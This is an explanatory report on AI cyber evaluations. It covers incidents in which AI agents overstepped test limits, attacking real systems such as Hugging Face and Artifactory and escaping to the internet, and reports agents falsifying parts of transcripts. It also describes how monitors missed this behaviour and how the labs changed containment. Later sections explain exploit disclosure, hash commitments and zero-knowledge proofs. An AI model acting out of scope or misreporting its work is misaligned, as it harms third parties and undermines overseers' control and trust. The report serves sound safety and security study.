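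Unclear instructions contributed to at least two of the three sets of events. Anthropic's prompts for the Irregular tasks didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they couldn't, but it didn't tell them what they could do on the internet. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

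Some tasks also had, or seemed to have, no permitted solution. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds when the prompt was correct, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The benchmark's creators estimate that more than 198 of the flaws can't be exploited. OpenAI's count is probably lower because its scoring also accepted flags captured through other flaws.

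None of the organisations closely monitored these tests as they ran. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it didn't cover these evaluations. OpenAI later ran the system's current version on the records and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI relied on general security monitoring. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

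The models' behaviour is the most disputed cause. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their reasoning suggested they believed it. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July assessment and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account of their beliefs.

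Anthropic changed its mind after replaying parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When the signs of a real target were clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the original incident, continued its attack in most of the replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck. These results seem to weaken the July report's suggestion that newer models respond better to real targets.

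Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation and reached a similar conclusion in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat this behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model says in its reasoning that nothing is real.

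Correcting the prompt's false statement about internet access would not be enough for a model that also explains away evidence of real victims. Evaluators need to contain such a model with a barrier that works whatever the prompt says.

### How much realism does a test need?

The evaluators had good reason to open the connections and switch off the filters. A real attacker targeting the photo viewer can download tools, read documentation and rent a server, so a model that can't do these things might fail for a reason that wouldn't stop the attacker. Filters cause a similar problem, as GPT-5.5's blocked ExploitGym runs showed.

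AISI says both choices were common practice in the field. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

Evaluators still accept that tests should be realistic, but they no longer think this justifies relying on the model's restraint. Anthropic says testing without safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. After its own investigation, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

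Most exploit-writing tests should work almost as well with the model disconnected from the internet. To attack an old version of the photo viewer, the model needs the program, its source code and some standard tools, and the evaluator can copy these in beforehand. Internet access can even make the score less accurate, because the model can look up the answer, as Kimi K3 did.

Restricting network access sacrifices more realism in tests of whole attacks, because a real intruder would use outside servers and accounts. AISI is building finer network controls into its ranges to keep some of that realism. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to have only a very narrow connection, so evaluators still need to monitor how a model uses even limited access.

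The argument for disabling safeguards applies only to those that interfere with the skill being tested. A filter that blocks exploit writing has to be off, or the test measures the filter. Evaluators can leave on a monitor that stops the model from attacking anything except its assigned target. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Evaluators could use that set-up only if it left the models' exploit scores roughly unchanged.

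Ruling out impossible tasks is harder. The designers of an invented target can build in an attack route and confirm that it works. With a real flaw, the surest proof that a task is possible is a working exploit, which somebody then has to write and store. Strictly requiring proof that every task is possible would also exclude tests like AISI's Zero Energy, which was informative partly because its designers knew of no way in.

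OpenAI is trying to solve the problem by training models to stop and report when a task seems broken. This should make tests safer, but a model that stops too readily would look less capable than it is, as some models probably did in the original ExploitGym experiments.

### What each organisation changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it. It is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and has put further controls between that work and the internet. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires staff to monitor the model's reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools. When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting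 it. Had these rules been in place earlier, they might have prevented the tests from resuming in early July.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new monitor that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape the test or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic also moved its riskiest cyber tests into stronger sandboxes.

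It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation
- have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, offline and under close supervision
- confirm that the task can be solved in principle
- state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed and where the network boundary lies
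- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope

The company wants these boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that the model has no access. An instruction applies whether or not the model has access, but if a claim of no access is false, as it was in Irregular's tests, the model may conclude that the internet it can see is part of the simulation.

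AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing. AISI still disables the developers' filters, and when it published the Zero Energy results in December, it noted that the models had run without their cyber safeguards.

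Irregular paused the affected evaluations and, according to OpenAI, added safeguards to the environment. OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it agrees on the scope of a test with them and how it handles requests for internet access.

Anthropic has published some evidence on whether its changes would work. Its live monitor reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Falsified transcripts can also mislead reviewers. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem for evaluators who review transcripts to catch cheating.

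Better-behaved models may help, but evaluators can't yet depend on them. Anthropic built a simulated task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent.

### Outside reviews and shared rules

The METR and Redwood review is the only independent investigation of these events with published findings. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked.

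The review covered how the agents behaved, but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so the public has only the company's word that the new controls work. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to rely on AI agents to read much of them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents as well. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its own incident. Neither review appears to have come out by early December.

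The same is true of a white paper on how to contain cyber evaluations, which OpenAI said on 4 August that Irregular was preparing. The paper would be particularly useful because Irregular has tested models from several developers and could describe mistakes that no single developer would see.

The closest thing to a shared standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which three US government agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's term for advanced AI, and the NSA is its signals intelligence agency.) Much of the advice matches what the developers had already adopted, including clear scope, minimal network access and the ability to shut an agent down quickly. The agencies also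 advise evaluators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

The guidance defines an incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits. This covers agents that use access left open as well as those that bypass a barrier, so an evaluator couldn't dismiss a case like Irregular's as a mere configuration error. The guidance also asks organisations to record near-misses, such as a test in which a connection was open but no agent used it.

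Other governments are also working on the problem. In October, AISI published plans to develop technical practices with industry, and the Australian government has issued guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

The American guidance doesn't set a common scale for incident severity, leaving that to future work, so two organisations could still rate the same event very differently. It also recommends that evaluators notify affected parties and the government and share information publicly. But the guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require Irregular to disclose how many of its clients' models reached real systems.

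## Can a result be proved while the exploit stays sealed?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept most of its evidence secret because nearly all the flaws were still unpatched. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) criticized the lack of public information, such as a false-alarm rate, for judging the claims. Anthropic could have answered by publishing the exploits, but that would also have given them to attackers.

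Cryptography can let outsiders check something about an exploit without seeing it. A published fingerprint shows only that a file existed on a certain date, while a zero-knowledge proof can show that an exploit works. Evaluators can also show the exploit to a few outsiders, which is much more common.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A hash function turns any file into a short, fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files with the same string.

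Suppose a researcher finds the photo viewer's missing size check and wants to prove it later without helping attackers now. The researcher could:

1. write a one-line report, "The missing check is in header.c", and add a random number 39 digits long
2. run the report and the number through a hash function, which gives a string such as 4be1…97d0
3. publish the string on 1 March
4. publish the report and the number on 1 June, after the patch is out

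Anyone can then hash the report and the number and check that the result matches the string from March. Cryptographers call the string a hash commitment, and publishing the report and the number is called opening the commitment.

Without the random number, attackers could guess the report. If the viewer has 400 source files, they could write the sentence once with each file name, hash every version and see which one matches. A computer would do this in a fraction of a second. With the number added, they would have to try up to 10³⁹ numbers for each file name. At a trillion tries a second, each file name would take up to about 30 billion billion years.

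A match shows only that the researcher had the text by 1 March, not that the report is true, that an exploit works or that an AI model wrote it. A dishonest researcher could also publish 400 fingerprints, one for each file, wait for someone else to report the flaw, and open only the correct guess. Readers can catch this only if they can see how many fingerprints the researcher never opened.

### What Anthropic sealed and what it has opened

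Carlini and colleagues published 15 hash commitments with their April account of Mythos Preview. These covered reports and exploits, including two chains of browser exploits and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They acknowledge in a footnote that the commitments prove nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty". Anyone could rule out an empty file by comparing its hash with the commitments, but they couldn't rule out a file of nonsense.

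Anthropic promised to reveal the details once fixes were in place, and the technical account set a deadline of 135 days after the company reported each flaw. All 15 commitments were still unopened in July, but Anthropic hadn't necessarily broken its promise, because the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August.

The company has since used commitments on a much larger scale. On 22 May it launched a public ledger of flaws found by its models. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a public security mailing list, gives the launch totals as 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers in 281 open-source projects. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and the ledger held 7,349 commitments. Some of the commitments are for flaws it hasn't reported yet.

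Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each commitment covers a hashed document that names the software, locates and describes the flaw, lists the steps to reproduce it and records how severe it seemed. The document includes only a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw, not the file itself. Anthropic can therefore publish the document while keeping the file sealed, and anyone who later obtains the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one.

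The listed contents don't include a separate random number like the one in the photo viewer example. The omission probably matters little, because an attacker would have to guess both the exact wording of a technical description and the fingerprint of a file they haven't seen.

Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, so readers can count the commitments it hasn't opened. The dates are less dependable, because each "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. To prove that a commitment existed by a given date, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger that someone other than Anthropic saved at the time.

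The best public count of opened commitments comes from VulnCheck's Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about five months after Project Glasswing began:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |
| Total | 2,736 |

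A project's name appears in the ledger only when Anthropic opens the entry. Garrity could name the projects behind the 202 fixed flaws, so about 7 percent of the commitments were open. Anthropic reported 629 patched flaws in its November update but didn't say how many entries it had opened.

Most of the unopened entries had already gone to maintainers, who could read the reports even though the public couldn't, so the low share isn't a sign of bluffing. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them.

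Garrity considered the withdrawn entries a worse sign because they outnumbered the fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 91 percent of reviewed findings were real. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the report, because the edited text has a new hash, so a withdrawal doesn't always mean a false alarm. Garrity's complaints about bookkeeping are stronger. The dashboard claimed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202, and the ledger's reveal dates didn't match the dates entries became public. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) had already reported ten entries still sealed after the company's usual deadline. Hashing guarantees that nobody changed a report after committing to it, but it doesn't ensure that the related records are accurate or that reports are released on time.

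### Proving that an exploit works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. For the photo viewer, the statement might be "I have a picture that makes version 1 run an unauthorised program". The checker learns that the prover has such a picture, but not what is in it.

Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, wanted much stronger evidence than the videos researchers often send when they seek a reward for a flaw. These videos show an exploit doing something that should be impossible, such as opening the calculator on the target computer. They are easy to fake, and they don't prove that the computer was set up as the researcher says. But if the researcher hands over the exploit first, the company may lower the reward.

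To make a proof, the prover runs the program on the secret input and records every step the processor takes. The prover then has to show that the hidden record meets four conditions:

- each step follows from the one before, according to the processor's rules
- every value the program reads from memory is the last value it wrote there
- the list of steps and the list of memory operations describe the same run
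- at some point the program does something it should never do

The prover can let a checker verify a hidden record by splitting it into shares for a group of imaginary participants, none of whom can read the record alone. The prover simulates the participants jointly checking the four conditions and commits to what each of them did. The checker then inspects all but one randomly chosen participant. The record stays secret because the checker never sees that participant's share. If the record is false, at least one participant must have broken the rules, and the checker misses this only if the participant left out is the one who broke them.

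With 64 participants, a cheating prover has a 1 in 64 chance of escaping detection in one check. The chance of escaping detection in 22 independent checks is 1 in 64²², or about 1 in 5 × 10³⁹. In practice, a hash function makes the random choices, so the prover can publish a single proof for anyone to check later.

### Which programs have researchers tested?

Green and colleagues proved exploits for Microcorruption, a capture-the-flag game in which players break into a simulated electronic lock. The lock runs on the MSP430, a small processor common in low-power devices. Each proof shows that a hidden input makes the program call its unlock command. These are four of the nine published results:

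| Exercise | How the exploit works | Processor cycles | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Uses a password stored in the program | 2,392 | 22 seconds | 7 seconds | 295 MB |
| Johannesburg | Gets past a secret value that guards memory | 6,311 | 26 seconds | 19 seconds | 332 MB |
| Novosibirsk | Misuses a text-formatting function | 19,833 | 89 seconds | 63 seconds | 1,100 MB |
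| Vladivostok | Gets past a random memory layout | 50,823 | 454 seconds | 152 seconds | 6,048 MB |

A few minutes of computing is little compared with the work of writing an exploit, but these programs are tiny. The system handles 216 instructions a second and adds 119 kilobytes to the proof for each instruction. A laptop can run a billion instructions in under a second. Proving that many at the same rate would take about 54 days and produce a proof of 119 terabytes.

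*Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a system that can handle larger, widely used software. It proves that flaws exist in old versions of the image converter GRIT, the video software FFmpeg, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let attackers read private data from a server's memory. Because Heartbleed leaks data without crashing the program, the system labels secret data and proves that some of it reached an output it shouldn't have.

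The fastest of these proofs took 3 minutes 40 seconds and the slowest 36 hours 45 minutes, with up to 460 gigabytes of data. The system saves work by simplifying the parts of a run that depend only on public information, and by revealing something about which parts of the program ran. The second shortcut could give an attacker a hint about where to look. A proof of a flaw is also weaker than a proof of an exploit, since a picture that makes the viewer write outside its memory may only trigger the flaw without being a working exploit.

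### What a valid proof can leave out

Green and colleagues warn that a prover who chooses the wrong statement to prove may produce a proof that passes every check but means nothing. For example, a proof that someone can take over the photo viewer with all its mitigations turned off would be valid, but it wouldn't show a threat to an ordinary user.

A proof can also mislead when a defence relies on randomness. Suppose the viewer loads at one of 256 places in memory and the exploit works at only one of them. A prover who works alone can try all 256 and publish only the proof for the one that succeeds, although a real attack would usually fail. If the checker picks the place at random, a successful proof is much better evidence that the exploit is reliable.

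The method also can't handle attacks that depend on the physical behaviour of memory chips or on hidden details of a processor's design. The proof reveals how long the exploit runs, unless the prover pads the run with extra steps. It also identifies the vulnerable program, so attackers learn that there is an exploitable flaw to find there.

The most important gap for an AI test is that the proof doesn't show who wrote the exploit. A company could prove that it has a working browser exploit even if its own engineers wrote most of it.

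### A real use, but not for software

Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* (2024) presented the system as a tool for researchers whose reports a software company might ignore. A journal version of the paper, *Cheesecloth* (2025), came out in November 2025. The best-known recent use of the idea keeps a different kind of attack secret.

In March 2026, Google announced an improved design, called a circuit, for using a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind many cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company withheld the circuit and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. According to Symbolic Software (2026), the proof shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size that correctly performs a key step of the attack on 9,024 sampled inputs.

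Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits, several of whose staff had worked with Green, published a proof of a circuit that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had no such circuit and had exploited bugs in Google's proof software to make a false statement pass. Google fixed the software, and its scientific claims stood. But a checker evidently has to trust the code that implements a proof as well as the mathematics.

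*Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had matched and improved the hidden circuits by early June. Gidney, one of Google's researchers, wrote that the team hadn't expected the proofs "to survive the year". Sealing an exploit could likewise allow time for a patch, but it wouldn't stop others from finding the same flaw.

### Hashing the answers to a test

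*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) applies hashing to the test instead of the result. An ordinary benchmark on a dangerous subject comes with an answer key, which can guide anyone who wants to misuse it. A hashmark publishes the questions in full but gives only the hashes of the answers. A developer hashes its model's answer to each question and compares that hash with the published one.

Several experts write the questions and hash their own answers. An auditor then sends each expert the other experts' questions and keeps only the questions for which enough experts' hashes match. This lets the auditor remove unreliable questions without seeing the answers.

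Bricman designed this method for question-and-answer tests, not for exploits. It needs short, unambiguous answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, because one different character changes the whole hash. Two working exploits for the same flaw can share almost no code, so comparing hashes would reject nearly every working exploit.

Even when answers are short, an attacker can break the seal by hashing every plausible answer until one matches. A yes-or-no question takes at most two tries. Bricman proposes a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that speed, checking 10,000 chemical names would take about a week on one core, or ten minutes on 1,000 rented cores.

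AI models make guessing easier. A model that rarely gives the right answer on its first try may give it within a hundred tries, and the attacker then has to hash only those hundred answers. So a model capable enough to be worth testing may also be able to help break the seal. Hashing also can't detect a model that deliberately answers wrongly.

### Showing the exploit to an outsider

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by letting a trusted outsider run the exploit. The outsider can restart the target, change its memory layout and try again. They can also read the record of the model's run, which may show whether the model did the work, whether people helped and whether it cheated.

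| Method | Shows that the exploit works | Shows that a model wrote it | Use in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | No | No | Anthropic has used it since April 2026 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, under the stated conditions | No | Still research |
| Hashed answers | No, tests knowledge only | No | Still research |
| Outside inspection | Yes | Yes, if the inspector sees the full record | Common |

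Inspection is also the only one of these methods that helps check claims that a model failed. A company that says its model falls short of OpenAI's Critical level has no exploit to seal, so outsiders need to see how hard the company tried to get one from the model, and preferably run the model themselves, as AISI does. Private task sets rely on the same kind of trust.

Anthropic's bug-finding programme uses inspection as well as commitments. By November, the six security firms it pays to check its models' findings had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. These reviews are stronger evidence than thousands of hashes, but they cover only the flaws and not the exploits for them. The confirmed total also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

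Paid inspectors may not be neutral. The firms and Claude both rated the severity of 1,868 findings, and the firms put 76 percent in the top two categories while Claude put 77 percent there. Among the flaws that both maintainers and Claude had rated by about September, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two categories and the maintainers put only 51.3 percent there, according to Garrity. The two comparisons cover different flaws, and maintainers may prefer to play down mistakes in their own code, so the gap doesn't prove that the firms' ratings were too high, but it does suggest that readers should want ratings from someone whom neither side pays.

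Inspection is slow, too. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and the outside firms had reviewed about one in six. The company calls human review the "rate limiting step" and sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that review. Each inspector who receives a working exploit could also leak it or have it stolen.

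## What happens to the working exploits that a test produces?

When an agent passes an exploit test, the evaluator has a working attack, usually in several copies. In the photo viewer example, the picture that takes over the viewer sits on the target computer and in the agent's working folder, and the record of the run may contain every version the agent tried. Anyone who checks the result needs a copy too. The evaluator has to decide who may hold these copies, when to delete them, whom to tell about the flaw and what to publish. Developers and benchmark creators have published fairly detailed rules about telling the software's maker, but much less about storage and deletion.

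### Who ends up with a copy

Scoring alone can spread an exploit to several companies. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues had judges based on OpenAI and Anthropic models read the exploits from most of the tested models. An exploit written by Google's Gemini therefore presumably passed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers. Some of the experiments also ran on machines rented from Google's cloud service.

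Lee and Brumley explain that ExploitBench's scoring program runs each file an agent submits in a new folder, then deletes the folder. But the agent still has its own copy, and the transcript shows how the agent built it. Cheng and colleagues add that Anthropic gave the benchmark's creators all the transcripts of its Claude trials. At least two organisations have therefore held records of Mythos Preview exploiting 21 V8 flaws.

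These exploits are valuable even though the flaws are known. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a given flaw against the version of V8 then in use. A criminal might also pay for an exploit if enough of the intended victims hadn't updated their software.

ExploitGym's ethics statement requires every flaw to be patched before it enters the benchmark, but does not limit how long anyone may keep the exploits that agents write for those flaws.

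### Telling the software's maker

If the exploit uses a zero-day, the evaluator's first job is to get the flaw fixed. Publishing the flaw at once could let attackers use it before a patch exists. But if the evaluator keeps quiet indefinitely, the maker may put off the repair while users remain exposed without knowing it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the evaluator reports the flaw privately to the maker and delays publication, often until a fixed deadline.

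The most common deadline is 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did the most to establish it after the team's founding in 2014. It is a convention, not a law, and the three leading American developers apply it differently:

- **Google** gives the maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to update. In July 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which company and product were affected.
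- **Anthropic** also starts from 90 days but allows up to 45 more before it publishes details. Together these make the 135-day limit that it set for Mythos Preview's flaws.
- **OpenAI** set no default deadline in the disclosure policy it published in June 2025.

Suppose an evaluator reports the photo viewer's flaw on 1 March and the maker releases a patch on 1 May. The details would normally come out on 31 May under Google's rules, and would come out by 14 July under Anthropic's. OpenAI's rules set no date.

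A policy with no fixed deadline is easier on volunteer maintainers, but it puts less pressure on companies that would rather not fix a flaw and makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the flaws from a test were fixed. A fixed deadline is better for accountability if the evaluator keeps to it, which Anthropic hasn't always done.

None of these deadlines requires anyone to publish an exploit. The technical details can describe the flaw, and the maker can normally reproduce and repair it using an input that triggers it. An exploit helps mainly when the maker doubts that the flaw is serious, so an evaluator can often report a flaw without sending the exploit and have one less copy to protect.

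A case from the summer of 2026 shows how quickly disclosure can happen. During its ExploitGym runs, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found evidence of the break-in on 5 July and reported the flaw behind it to JFrog the next day. OpenAI later reported other Artifactory flaws, including the one its agents used to reach the internet. By 28 July, the release notes for a new version of Artifactory listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026).

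However, the agents had first used the flaw on 26 June, ten days before OpenAI reported it on 6 July. A disclosure deadline normally runs from the day a person reports the flaw. If nobody reads a test's records, an agent can have a working zero-day exploit for weeks before anyone reports the flaw.

### Can maintainers keep up?

The 90-day convention developed when people found flaws one at a time. Between late May and early November 2026, Anthropic sent open-source projects about 21 new reports a day. By then, each project had received seven or eight on average, and some projects have only a few volunteers.

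Maintainers had responded to 71 percent of the reports, and Anthropic counted patches for 12 percent of the flaws. Thousands of reported flaws therefore had no confirmed patch, and an exploit for any of the serious ones would still have been dangerous. Many of the reports were recent, and some described duplicates or bugs that weren't worth fixing, so the low patch rate doesn't show that maintainers were slow.

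False reports take up time as well. In January 2026, the lead developer of the networking program curl announced that the project would stop paying cash rewards for reported flaws. He blamed a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Testing whether a flaw is exploitable before reporting it should help, because reports confirmed by a person or an exploit should waste less of a maintainer's time.

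The backlog also means that stored exploits keep working for longer. If the Linux kernel's developers took 90 days to fix the flaws behind the 948 exploits that OpenAI's agents wrote in October, anyone who kept those exploits would have hundreds of attacks on current software during that time. Sending a tested patch with each report is a better way to shorten that period than publishing the flaws sooner, which would expose users.

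### What benchmark creators publish

Most exploit benchmarks use patched flaws, so their creators can publish more freely. ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, takes its material from public databases and bug trackers, and one co-author's page for it links to a public code repository. If a test reveals an unknown flaw or a new exploitation technique, the team promises to withhold the related files until a patch is available or 90 days have passed.

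The rule lets the team release the files after 90 days even if the maker hasn't fixed the flaw. If a fix takes 120 days, the files could be public for a month before users can protect themselves. The rule also suits new techniques less well than new flaws. A technique for getting past a mitigation may work against many programs, with no single maker to notify, and blocking it may require a redesign that takes far longer than 90 days.

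The ExploitGym paper also describes one complete exploit, by GPT-5.4, stage by stage. The authors chose a fairly safe example, because the model wrote the exploit against a version of V8 with several defences off and could no longer run its own code when they turned those defences on. The account helps readers judge whether the model's success reflects real skill, which a score alone can't do.

Lee and Brumley have released more, making public ExploitBench's code, its test environments, and the transcripts of every publicly available model. They also fixed the version of every software component so that the vulnerable copies of V8 will still build and run the same way years from now. This lets other teams repeat the experiment exactly and adds little danger for anyone who has updated their browser.

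The rule for publishing transcripts worked well in May. It covered only models that the public could use, so it didn't require publishing Mythos Preview's transcripts, which contained nearly all the complete exploits. But the rule depends on who can use a model, regardless of what its transcripts contain. GPT-6 Astra has since exploited all 41 flaws. If a public model did the same, the rule would require publishing all 41 exploits.

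Even when exploits for an old flaw are already public, as they are for many, an agent can write a better one. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw from 2023 for which Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the known exploits worked only some of the time.

CVE-Bench, the set of 40 critical web application flaws, shows how much work a published exploit can save an attacker. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) made a reference exploit for every flaw to prove that the task was possible. Setting up each application and reproducing the exploit took a person 5 to 24 hours. For some flaws they had no published example and worked from the description and the patch. The benchmark's data and code are on GitHub. The flaws became public in May and June 2024, about nine months before the paper, so website owners had had plenty of time to update, but an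 attacker could still use a ready-made exploit against sites that had not.

In May 2026, Anthropic released the dataset and harness for SCONE-bench, which measures simulated theft from smart contracts. A thief would learn little from the exploits, because each task is based on a past attack that a separate project, DefiHackLabs, had already collected. The harness may be more useful, because a thief could adapt it to search contracts that still hold money. Security researchers could use it in the same way to warn the owners.

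### Open release or restricted access?

Cheng and colleagues call for more high-quality public benchmarks, built by people who know the field well. Public tests let outsiders check a developer's claims and find mistakes, such as the scoring loopholes in CVE-Bench. They also let small companies and universities do research that only a few laboratories could otherwise do.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-driven attacks are inevitable because attackers can download open models and strip out the safeguards. They write that restrictions on access "fall apart once models become widely available". They conclude that defenders should build benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack and train agents to carry out the attacks.

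This is a strong argument for building such tests but a weaker one for publishing everything they produce. A downloadable model stays useful to attackers for years, so keeping a similar model private may achieve little. But an exploit for an unpatched flaw loses much of its value once people install the fix, so keeping it secret for a few months can prevent real harm. Zhuo and colleagues also want limits rather than complete openness. They would confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and pass the lessons on to agents that can only defend.

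The reasons for restricting working exploits also apply to failed runs. Wang and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could turn an agent's partial progress into a working exploit. A transcript that ends one step short may be nearly as useful to an expert as a finished attack, even though it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

Some dataset creators let people apply for access. OpenCyberRange shares its *PostExploitBench* dataset only with individuals whose requests the maintainers have reviewed by hand, and asks applicants to use an institutional email address. Users must agree not to share the files, put the vulnerable services on the public internet, or use any of the material to train or improve a model.

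The maintainers can't easily tell whether someone breaks these promises after downloading the files, but they know who has received a copy, which would help them trace a leak. The terms are also useful to honest developers, who need to keep the tasks out of their training data for their models' scores to be valid.

Another option is to restrict the model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program switch off some of the filters for approved security work. The ExploitGym team used both. Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic's program lets the company block suspicious requests from everyone else more aggressively without cutting off defenders.

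Defenders who haven't applied for trusted access in advance may be unable to get help when they suddenly need it. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it relied on open models, especially the Chinese model GLM-5.2, to decode what the attackers had sent. OpenAI added the company to its trusted-access programme afterwards. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". He has a commercial interest in this, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the company's experience supports his point.

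Trusted access determines who can get a model to write an exploit. Approved researchers still need rules on who may keep the exploit and how to handle it.

### Sending exploits across borders

Export law can apply when a tester sends an exploit to a software maker in another country. The main international rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and sensitive technology. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software". Many exploits fit the definition, which covers software that is designed to get past a computer's defences or avoid detection, and that takes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

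The controls cover products specially designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also cover the technology needed to develop intrusion software, which can include technical know-how. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence just to explain a flaw to a foreign company, so in 2017 the members exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them.

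The United States adopted these controls and exemptions in rules that took effect in March 2022. The rules allow many other exports of security tools without a licence, but are stricter about exports to sanctioned countries and to government customers in certain other countries, including China. American export rules also generally do not cover information that is already public.

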